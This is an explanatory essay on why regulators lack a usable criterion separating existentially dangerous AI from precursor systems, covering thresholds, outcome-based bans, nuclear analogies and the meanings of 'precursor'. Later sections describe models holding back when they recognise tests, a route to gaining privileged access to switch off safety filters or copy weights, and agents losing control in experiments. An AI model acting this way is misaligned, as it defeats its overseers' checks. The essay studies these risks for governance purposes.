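# Why no one yet knows how to write a usable safety criterion that separates existentially dangerous AI systems from precursor systems

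## What is a safety criterion for AI, and what makes one usable?

A safety criterion for AI is a written rule that sorts AI systems, or activities such as training them, into permitted and restricted, and that someone can apply before harm occurs. Regulators need one because they must decide whether a company may train a new model, keep one it has already trained, or release it to the public before the model has hurt anyone. They cannot reason back from an injury as a court would, so they have to rely on the text of the rule and whatever the company and outsiders have measured.

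The United States ran into this problem in 2026, when it apparently drew a line between the AI models its policy covers and those it doesn't, but the public cannot tell which side a given model falls on. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (2026) on advanced AI and security. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, it calls for a classified set of benchmarks (standard tests) of models' ability to mount cyberattacks, so that officials can decide which ones count as a "covered frontier model" (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*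 reported. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question.

Sorting AI systems by danger matters most when the harm would be irreversible. An existentially dangerous system is an AI system that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A precursor system cannot itself cause such a catastrophe, but its further development or use could produce a system that can. For example, a model might pose no threat to human control but do AI research well enough to design a successor that would. A rule meant to prevent the catastrophe must therefore distinguish dangerous systems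 from their precursors, and precursors from all other software.

### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

The *International AI Safety Report* describes the stages in which developers build a frontier model. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model until it has learned their patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, a method called reinforcement learning. They then turn the model into a working system by adding web access, memory, filters, and software called scaffolding that lets it plan and act over many steps. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

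After that the company deploys the system, either for its own staff or for customers. It may keep the model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) on its own computers, or publish them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights. The company continues to update the system for as long as it offers the product.

A rule can apply at any of these moments, but each has a drawback. Before pre-training, an inspector can count chips but cannot observe what the finished model will do. At the end of pre-training, the inspector can test the model, but it is still unfinished, and the remaining work has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A rule that waits for public release lets the inspector examine a complete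 product, but it misses everything the company has already been doing with the model in-house, which could include using it to build the next one.

### Four kinds of threshold

Most proposed criteria are thresholds, points fixed in advance above which extra measures become necessary. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four main kinds by what each one measures.

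A compute threshold is a limit or trigger based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, used 10²⁶ FLOP. In both cases, training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger itself.

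A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets it at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. The usual example is help with biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. To learn whether a model has reached the threshold, testers need good elicitation, which means working to bring out the most the model can do.

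Red lines are capabilities or behaviours that count as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several. One is that no AI system should be able to copy itself or make better versions of itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes one from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, brought together experts from nuclear power, aviation and AI to discuss whether AI could have a similar threshold. Some participants thought this would be difficult because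 frontier systems are too new to have much of an accident record and can do so many things that nobody can list the ways they might fail. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds.

Writers don't use these terms consistently. Some include the required safeguards in the definition of a capability threshold, while others treat them as a response to crossing it. In its safety framework, which links capabilities to safeguards, OpenAI uses "risk thresholds" for what most people would call capability thresholds. A regulator might also combine the different kinds of threshold, using compute to decide which models to test, capability to decide what happens next, and risk to justify where the capability threshold is set.

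### False alarms and misses

A safety criterion can produce false alarms, which restrict harmless systems, and misses, which permit dangerous ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider both errors in the narrower question of which companies should undergo an outside audit. A company that poses little risk could face a burdensome audit, or a dangerous one could receive little or no scrutiny. The researchers suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could reduce the total number of errors by granting quick exemptions, but they expect some imprecision to be unavoidable.

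In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues analysed, one respondent said that a compute threshold set too low would subject too many models to extra reporting every year, while one set too high would become "a decorative measure". As long as the regulator keeps measuring the same quantity, moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. Reducing both errors requires a measurement that tracks the danger more closely.

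Regulators of ordinary products learn from the dangers they miss. When a product hurts someone, the maker recalls it and the regulator tightens the rule. An existentially dangerous AI system might leave no one to tighten the rule, so missing such a system is far worse than wrongly flagging one that isn't, though how much worse is disputed.

### Six tests of usability

Whether a criterion is any use to the official in the opening example comes down to six questions:

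- Can someone measure the quantity before harm occurs?
- Can outsiders verify the measurement?
- Does the quantity track the danger?
- Is it hard to game?
- Will it last as the technology changes?
- Is the wording precise enough to carry penalties?

Measurement is already a problem. Some experts at a November 2024 meeting pointed to a significant gap between what they would like to measure in AI and what anyone knows how to measure (OECD, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

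Verification is a separate problem from measurement because the developer is usually best placed to measure a system, but has a financial stake in the result and legitimate secrets to keep. Classified benchmarks are also hard to verify, since the government may know exactly what it measured but nobody else can check.

Past regulation offers some evidence on tracking and durability. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, uses "governance misspecification" for a law whose chosen term was a poor proxy for its purpose from the start or became one later. Its example is the American export control on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that the government had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective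 at keeping computing power from adversaries. Brundage and colleagues see the same thing happening in AI. Early regulations counted the compute used in pre-training, but reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use then became relatively more important. They warn that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year.

People game a rule when they aim to meet its number rather than its purpose. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer could comply with a legal limit on computing power but defeat its purpose by keeping pre-training just below the limit and putting the remaining computing power into later stages that the limit does not count.

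A safety criterion must be precise enough to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in company policies about biological weapons, captures the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two honest inspectors could read the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful, and a company facing a fine would have reason to dispute any finding that it was.

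Two of the six requirements start to conflict when the rule is written more exactly. Several of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that a red line tracks the real risk less closely as its definition becomes more exact, for instance when it turns into a score on a particular benchmark. One of them said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes." Brundage and colleagues argue, however, that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and that companies can predict how the rule will treat them. They think this helps explain why laws so often rely on computing power, revenue or spending.

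A precise criterion can still track danger well enough to be worth having, as a speed limit does. Participants in the OECD's November 2024 meeting also compared thresholds to speed limits, and said that a threshold suits cases where risk rises substantially once some value is exceeded, but may not suit others. It is an open question whether any quantity an inspector can measure in an AI system tracks danger as well as speed does on the road.

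### What experts wanted in 2024

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, published in August 2025, is the best record of what specialists think about these questions. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers outside it, and 166 took part (43.8%). Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). All questions were optional, so the number of answers varies. The public consultation ran alongside the survey and had 45 participants and open questions.

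Respondents liked nearly every quality on offer:

| A threshold should be… | Mean score |
|---|---|
| verifiable by external actors | 1.56 |
| future-proof | 1.47 |
| enforceable by government | 1.46 |
| justified by explicit argument | 1.42 |
| adjusted for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| harmonised between countries | 1.14 |
| quantitative, or a range of numbers | 0.62 |

The questionnaire defined "future-proof" as updated periodically, so the high score shows support for revising thresholds, but is little evidence of whether a fixed threshold could last. Numbers make a rule easy to enforce, yet 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should include them (bottom row), the largest neutral share for any statement.

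Respondents broadly agreed on process. They rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and, more mildly, letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels drawn from many groups (1.08) and several kinds of threshold for different purposes (1.13). They also agreed on the obstacles, above all conflicts of interest (1.54) and companies playing down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44), followed by the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23) and the limits of existing model tests (1.21).

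The statement that some thresholds should use compute drew the widest spread of answers in the survey and averaged only 0.28. Most respondents agreed that compute alone should never determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). Respondents from private companies leaned against using compute even to choose which systems need a closer look (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

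They were also unsure how much force a threshold should have. They agreed that crossing a red line should pause development (1.27). But their average response was 0.00 on whether unreliable risk estimates are a reason to keep risk thresholds out of strict rules, such as an automatic bar on release. A prohibition based on calculated risk would be a strict rule, so this result is discouraging for anyone drafting one.

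Some participants doubted that thresholds are the right tool for advanced AI, because they are hard to set and measure. The survey had no question about this, so we can't tell how many shared the doubt. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the 98 statements about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable.

The answers date from autumn 2024, before post-training and inference-time compute had become such large sources of progress, so opinions may have changed since, particularly on compute. The questionnaire also covered advanced AI and severe risks in general. None of its statements addressed how to recognise a system that is harmless today but leads to a harmful one.

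## Is it enough to ban AI that could cause extinction?

The most direct safety criterion is whether an AI could cause human extinction, with any AI that could do so banned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to advanced AI, takes this approach in a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is an outcome definition, which classifies a system by the result it could produce, whatever its design, size or training.

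The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is much shorter and has drawn far more signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, released it on 22 October 2025, and it had almost 65,000 signatures by that month's newsletter. The outcome, safe and controllable development, appears in the conditions for lifting the ban. The accompanying note describes superintelligence by comparison with people, as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

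An outcome definition covers exactly the AI systems that could cause extinction, so a company can't get around it by keeping some measurement below a limit. It would also remain valid however engineers build AI, but it is hard to apply to actual systems.

### Applying the definition to one model

Suppose a company has finished training a model called Heron, and an inspector has a month to decide whether MIRI's definition covers it. Heron writes excellent software, has extensive knowledge of biology and can work alone for days.

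The inspector can't directly test whether Heron could destroy humanity, because a successful test would do so and a failed one would show only that this attempt failed. So she tests parts of the ability separately, such as whether Heron can break into a replica of a power company's network, plan a difficult laboratory procedure, or earn money under a false identity. If Heron manages seven parts out of ten, the definition gives her no way to turn that result into a verdict, since Heron might find a route to extinction that needs only six of them, or a route that nobody thought to test. The three failures may also mislead her if her team did a poor job of eliciting Heron's abilities, or if Heron recognised the test and held back.

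She could instead run Heron in a simulated world. But a simulation has only the defences and weaknesses its designers put there, so a model that wins has beaten their guess about the world, which may be wrong.

The larger problem is that whether Heron could cause extinction depends partly on the world around it. Suppose its most promising route is a virus, which it would order in pieces from companies that make DNA. That route is closed if every company screens its orders, but opens if one stops, even though Heron hasn't changed. The danger also depends on how quickly people patch their software, how many chips Heron could run copies of itself on, and whether other AI systems are defending against it. The same model could therefore be legal in March and illegal in June. Licensing Heron would mean forecasting the world's defences, and if the company published the weights, the forecast would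 have to hold for as long as anyone kept a copy.

The word "could" is also ambiguous, since it might mean a one in a thousand chance of success or a one in two chance. An AI that took permanent control of the future but left people alive would be existentially dangerous, yet a definition that covers only destruction might exclude it.

When the evidence isn't decisive, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. The company keeps its model if the inspector has to prove that Heron could end humanity. If the company instead has to prove that Heron couldn't, it will struggle, as would the developer of any highly capable model, including many harmless ones. The October statement puts the burden on developers, which is the cautious choice, but an official would still have to decide which projects count as developing superintelligence.

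### The case for naming precursors

Katalina Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, makes a lawyer's case against banning AI on the basis that it could cause extinction. She had heard campaigners call for a ban on AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental work) and define AGI as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to extinction. She argues that a ban must act before the harm, whereas a rule that depends on extinction can't trigger until nobody is left to enforce it. She therefore argues that lawmakers should prohibit the measurable features that make the catastrophe possible, such as a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically, and attach strict liability to them, meaning liability without proof of fault or intent.

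Her argument holds only against a ban on AI that *does* cause extinction. MIRI's wording covers AI that *could* cause it, and officials often act on what could happen. A city can close a bridge that could collapse, because engineers can calculate the load it will bear. The inspector examining Heron has no such calculation, so she lacks evidence, which in practice is nearly as bad as a problem of logic.

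Hernández's legal precedents vary in how well they fit. European product liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took every care, but the customer can claim only after an injury. American export control fits better, since supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. European data protection law also fits better, since regulators can fine a company for inadequate security before any breach. However, "adequate" security is a fuzzy standard, so this precedent shows that regulators can act early without a sharp line.

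She also worries about penalties. The EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those that score citizens on their social behaviour. In her reading, though, it lets companies build these systems internally and punishes violations mainly with fines. She expects an AGI ban to copy this model, and companies to treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

One reader objected that most proposals for an AGI ban already rely on computing power or chips. Hernández conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had campaigners' language in mind. MIRI's treaty supports the objection. It defines any unauthorised development above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and the "dangerous AI activities" it covers include precursor steps. An inspector would therefore never have to decide whether Heron could destroy humanity. The outcome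 definition works well as an explanation of why the limits exist.

### What the nuclear numbers do

Hernández models a good ban on nuclear arms control. She argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by drawing sharp lines around precursors: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km, and a zero-yield limit on tests. Official sources largely confirm her figures, but the first three don't separate legal from illegal in the way she suggests.

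The plutonium and uranium figures come from the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Each is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, as Hernández says. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. This is the amount in 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or about 28 kg enriched to 90%.

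Inspectors use these quantities to plan their work so they can conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more. The glossary has no legal status. The legal ban is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to make or acquire any, and they accept safeguards on all their fissionable material in peaceful use. Such a country can hold tonnes of plutonium under inspection but may not use even 7 kg of it to make a bomb.

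Experts dispute even these planning figures. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, according to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). If the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so any change becomes a political fight over money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures to about an eighth of their current values.

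The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) describes as an informal standard among a group of countries, not a treaty. A missile or drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km falls into Category I, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm, and governments start from a strong presumption against exporting it. The regime controls transfers but leaves countries free to build such missiles for themselves. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, each government has the final say over its own exports. The guidelines also add a judgement about intent to the numerical threshold, because a government should presume against exporting *any* missile, listed or unlisted, that it judges to be intended for use with weapons of mass destruction.

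The United States has also loosened the line under commercial pressure. In 2020 it began treating some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, which is less restricted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 it reinterpreted the rules again to make drone sales easier (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

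Zero yield comes closest to what Hernández has in mind, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion. But the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Arms Control Association says the "zero yield" reading rests on the negotiating record. Zero was chosen because the nuclear powers could not agree on a permitted size of explosion, not for technical reasons. China had rejected an American position that the Acronym Institute summarises as "zero = 4 lb".

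In *Article I*, a US government commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, officials explain that they decided from the outset not to seek a technical definition of a nuclear explosion because it was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty also rejected a proposal to ban preparations for a test, partly because preparations were "too difficult to define" and too costly to verify. That proposal would have banned precursors, and the negotiators thought such a ban was harder to write than a ban on the explosion itself.

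### Why AI has no critical mass

The nuclear comparison holds in one respect. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the weight matters for a known physical reason. A critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that will sustain a nuclear chain reaction, given its shape, density and surroundings. The IAEA warns against confusing its "significant quantities" with critical masses, partly because significant quantities allow for losses in manufacturing. Still, physics limits how far people can disagree about these quantities, and even the critics who wanted them cut to an eighth proposed thresholds in kilograms.

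AI has no comparable theory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues detail MIRI's proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they propose conservative limits. Measuring abilities directly doesn't remove the problem, because abilities have no common unit. Two 4 kg lumps of plutonium make 8 kg, but no one knows how to add skill at hacking to skill at virology and get a total that predicts a catastrophe.

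Searching for a threshold might itself be dangerous. A commenter on Hernández's post pointed out that physicists can work out a critical mass by firing neutrons at nuclei and studying the reactions, with little or no risk of an explosion. AI developers who looked for a similar threshold by training ever more capable models could discover it only after crossing it.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material as an amount for which it can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. This test is workable because physics does exclude a bomb below some amount, even if experts disagree about where that point lies. Another commenter proposed a similar rule for AI, under which every system would count as AGI unless someone could verify that it was incapable. A critic replied that by the same reasoning a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon, since it contains traces of a hydrogen isotope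 that can undergo fusion. A physicist can quickly show that the water is not a weapon. Without a comparable theory for AI, it is still easy to clear a program that only predicts protein shapes, but hard to clear a model like Heron.

The nuclear rules support a different design from the one Hernández bases on them. For countries without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the weapon, puts all their fissionable material in peaceful use under safeguards, and leaves the numerical limits to the inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise start with a definition based on outcomes and set measurable limits under it, much as MIRI's does. But the nuclear negotiators had the advantage of knowing what a nuclear weapon was, because several countries had already exploded one.

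### Can the law live with a fuzzy line?

A ban may not need sharp lines. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the blogger TsviBT disclaims any knowledge of policy but notes that courts already rule on things nobody can observe directly. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed. Insider trading may depend on mental states that are even harder to establish. Governments also restrict kinds of research, such as human cloning and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. And the police would presumably shut down a company that hired nuclear scientists to blow up a city, even if the staff had so far only done mathematics on a whiteboard.

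TsviBT suggests making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description is to make one. People could evade such a law, but it might still slow the work, since researchers generally want to publish and have society's approval.

This approach judges people's intent instead of systems, which courts know how to do from emails, budgets and job advertisements. Many leading AI companies openly say they aim to build superintelligence, so intent would be easy to prove, at least until a ban gave them a reason to stop saying so. But a company that wanted only a better programming assistant could build a dangerous system by accident, and a law about intent would not cover it. TsviBT also admits that defining AGI remains "very hairy", because the definition would have to cover a general-purpose scientific AI that its makers insist is only a tool.

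Hernández replies that ordinary law can be fuzzy because society survives its mistakes. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible wrong, but only to a few people. Murder also carries a prison sentence, which discourages people from testing the line. She compares an AGI ban to corporate tax, where multinationals stay within the letter of the law and, by her rough guess, still do perhaps 80% of what it was meant to prevent. An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that degree would be worthless.

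Hernández is right that the consequences of error are different here, but that supports a wide rule more than a precise one. If missing a dangerous system is far worse than stopping a harmless one, lawmakers may want companies to be unsure how close they can safely go. Her tax example supports this, since tax advisers help clients avoid liability by studying exactly where the line is. A commenter with experience of Japan's tax authority said it deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes schemes that violate the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but won't be bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. This is one person's account. Hernández replied that companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules, which is a serious problem for any national ban, whether vague or precise.

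A precise rule can still cover the wrong things. Hernández cited the former US ban on assault weapons as carefully drafted because it listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. Another commenter replied that many of the listed features were largely cosmetic, and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. In his view, those features had little to do with how many people guns killed.

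TsviBT's argument holds for laws about intent, and it shows that vagueness alone doesn't necessarily make a ban unworkable. But it doesn't make the outcome definition a usable test for a finished model. The definition of murder is vague in borderline cases, but judges and jurors can reason from the thousands of clear cases they have seen, whereas nobody has seen a clear case of an AI that could destroy humanity.

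### Definitions by human-level ability

Many definitions compare AI with people, which avoids the inspector's worst problem because she can safely test a model on ordinary work. The October statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and Scher and colleagues define AGI as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that AI do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields.

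These similar-sounding definitions can lead to very different verdicts. Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have since moved much closer to the present, and part of the 69-year gap reflects the time companies would need to put the machines to work. Even so, the gap suggests that "human level" does not refer to a single point.

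AI systems are also uneven, which makes any overall comparison with humans hard to apply. Suppose the inspector gives Heron 100 mental tasks from many occupations. It beats the best specialists on 60, matches an ordinary professional on 25, and fails 15 that most trained people manage. If the rule bans only systems that match humans on all tasks, Heron passes as safe, and its maker could keep it that way by leaving one skill untrained. If the rule bans systems that match humans on most tasks, Heron is over the line at 85 out of 100. But if the inspector weights each task by the wages people earn for it, and the 15 failures include much of teaching, nursing and management, Heron could fall back under the line. She must also decide which humans to compare it with, because its score drops from 85 to 60 against the best specialists.

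Legislators have struggled to define even "AI", which is easier to define than "AI that could cause extinction". Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collected 100 legal definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. About a quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions broad enough to cover a dollar-store calculator, and another third had no definition. A calculator isn't dangerous, even though it far outperforms people at arithmetic.

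An AI system can also be dangerous without being broadly capable. According to Weitzel, OpenAI announced a model in December 2024 that was better at competitive programming than all but 174 people. A system with a similar lead in hacking or virology could be dangerous while still failing at much of what an office worker does. The danger could instead come from a combination of systems. A commenter on Hernández's post recalled PASTA, the name that Holden Karnofsky, then a philanthropist, gave in 2021 to AI that automates scientific and technological progress. It could consist of many specialised programs working together, none of which would match a human in every area.

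In this respect, Scher and colleagues worry most about AI systems' skill at AI research. They expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence, and they want to stop development before an AGI can automate building its successors. That ability might account for only one or two of the hundred tasks on Heron's scorecard.

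## What makes an AI system a precursor to a dangerous one?

An inspector who can't tell whether a finished model could destroy humanity might do better to act earlier, against the systems that lead to such a model. Hernández wants the law to target these earlier systems, and MIRI's draft treaty also covers precursor steps. But people use "precursor" to mean three different things, and the inspector would need different knowledge to recognise each.

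### Three meanings of one word

Some people use "precursor" to mean a model that more training or better tools would make dangerous. To apply this to Heron, the inspector has to know what Heron could become. She can learn part of this by spending a few weeks improving it herself, with extra training and better software around it. Her result is only a minimum for how dangerous Heron could become, because the company may know a better method, or someone may invent one next year.

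Others use "precursor" to mean a model that can help build a dangerous successor. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that AI could automate a significant part of AI research in the near future. The inspector would have to find out how much of the research Heron can do, how much that speeds up the company's work (which is hard to measure), and whether the company has enough chips to use Heron this way. She would also have to judge whether a successor that doesn't exist yet would be dangerous.

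"Precursor" can also mean a model with one of the abilities that together could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. Hernández's examples are mostly of this kind, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill introduced in September 2026, lists six precursor traits. Component abilities are the easiest to test. The inspector could find out this afternoon whether Heron can copy itself to a second machine, but she has no reason to think the answer matters. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s without threatening human control of the future, so she needs to know which other abilities would make copying dangerous.

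Three imaginary systems show how far the meanings diverge:

| System | Would more training or better tools make it dangerous? | Can it help build a dangerous successor? | Does it have a component ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge model fresh from pre-training | Perhaps | Not yet | Not yet |
| A narrow program that invents better training methods | No | Yes | No |
| A computer worm | No | No | Yes, it copies itself |

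A ban on self-copying would cover the worm but not the other two, which are the ones a regulator should worry about. The remedies also differ. A company can address concerns about copying by cutting off a model's network access, but that doesn't limit what the model could become after another three months of training.

### Why "could lead to" covers everything

The phrase "could lead to" causes problems even if everyone agrees on what it means. Imagine a series of models numbered 0 to 100, each slightly better than the last. Model 0 sorts spam, and Model 100 is the first that is existentially dangerous. A company could turn any model into the next one with a month's work.

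Now suppose the law restricts every system that could be developed into a dangerous one. Model 99 qualifies because a month's work turns it into Model 100. Model 98 also qualifies, because two months' work turns it into Model 99 and then Model 100. The same reasoning applies to every earlier model, back to the spam filter.

The chain argument works because "could lead to" puts no limit on the number of steps. It resembles the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, but that puzzle depends on a vague word, while the chain argument works even if everyone knows that the danger starts exactly at Model 100.

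Lawmakers could restrict only models within five months' work of the danger, which would cover Models 95 to 99. But they would have to know which model is number 100, and the amount of work remaining can change while the model stays the same. If someone discovers a training method that halves the work, Model 90 goes from ten months away to five and becomes a restricted system.

They could instead add a probability. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of happening, since money may run out or a method may fail, and suppose the steps are independent. Model 99 then has a 95% chance of leading to Model 100, Model 98 has about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95), and the figure keeps shrinking back along the chain. The number of models the law restricts depends on where lawmakers set the cut-off and on the chance of each step:

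| Chance that each step happens | Models restricted at a 50% cut-off | At a 10% cut-off | At a 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 44 | 89 |
| 99% | 68 | all 100 | all 100 |

A probability cut-off does stop the spread, at least if each step is 95% likely. But no forecaster can tell a 95% step from a 99% one, and with a 50% cut-off, the law would restrict 13 models if the steps are 95% likely and 68 if they are 99% likely.

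Competition among many developers creates another difficulty. If somebody will almost certainly build Model 100 whatever happens, then every earlier model, including the spam filter, has a high chance of being followed by it. The law could instead be based on how much a particular model *raises* the chance of a dangerous one, compared with a world without that model. This would make the spam filter legal, but it might also make Model 99 legal, because its maker could argue that a rival would have built an equivalent within weeks anyway.

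### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

A model's ability depends on its tools, how long it runs, what further training it gets and how many copies work together. This is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favors assessing the whole system, including tools, scaffolding and interfaces. The chain described so far leaves out this variation by treating each model's ability as fixed.

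Running many copies of an AI model can greatly increase what it can do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, estimated that the top teams in frontier AI research had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each. He thought that a model able to stand in for one of them might, once copied, be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. An inspector who tested only one copy would see the abilities of one competent researcher.

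Software around the model can also supply abilities the model lacks. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, on the grounds that its model couldn't scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a route to harm that such an argument can miss. A model learns about the computers it runs on while doing its normal work. It then combines file reads and configuration changes, each harmless alone, to gain privileged access, which it uses to switch off safety filters or copy its weights elsewhere. The software coordinating these steps provides the stealth, so DeepMind's tests of the model in isolation wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

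In one experiment with AI agents, the same models produced very different results depending on the conditions around them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) varied three conditions: pressure to reach a goal, weakened constraints, and an opportunity to do something unsafe. When weakened constraints and an opportunity were both present, the rate at which agents lost control rose from 0% to 55%. Pressure made things worse only when both were present, and the ability to do the unsafe thing was not enough by itself. In a follow-up with all three conditions, five models each worked through ten new kinds of task five times. Every task had a legitimate solution and nobody gave a malicious instruction, but the agents lost control in 62% of the 250 runs. "Loss of control" here is on the scale of an ordinary work task, which is far from losing control of the future.

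The inspector therefore has to decide which version of Heron to test. If she tests the product as the company sells it, her verdict no longer applies once somebody connects a new tool. If she tests Heron with the best tools and the most copies she can afford, she gets a more cautious answer, but someone with a larger budget could still make it more capable. The company can at least promise to bring Heron back for inspection after each change, but nobody can make that promise once the company has published the weights.

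### What experts don't agree on

All three meanings would be easier to apply if experts knew which abilities a catastrophe requires. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. They concluded that an approach based on capabilities and propensities (what a model can do and what it tends to do) would be ideal, but that policymakers could not yet act on one. They found no consensus on three points.

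One open question is which abilities an AI system would need to be existentially dangerous. Large groups of experts shaped both the *International AI Safety Report* and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, but the two documents only partly agree. Both include deception, AI research, a system's awareness of its own situation, and its ability to copy itself and adapt. The safety report adds persuasion, hacking and an understanding of other minds, while the code includes behaviours such as seeking power and resisting changes to the system's goals.

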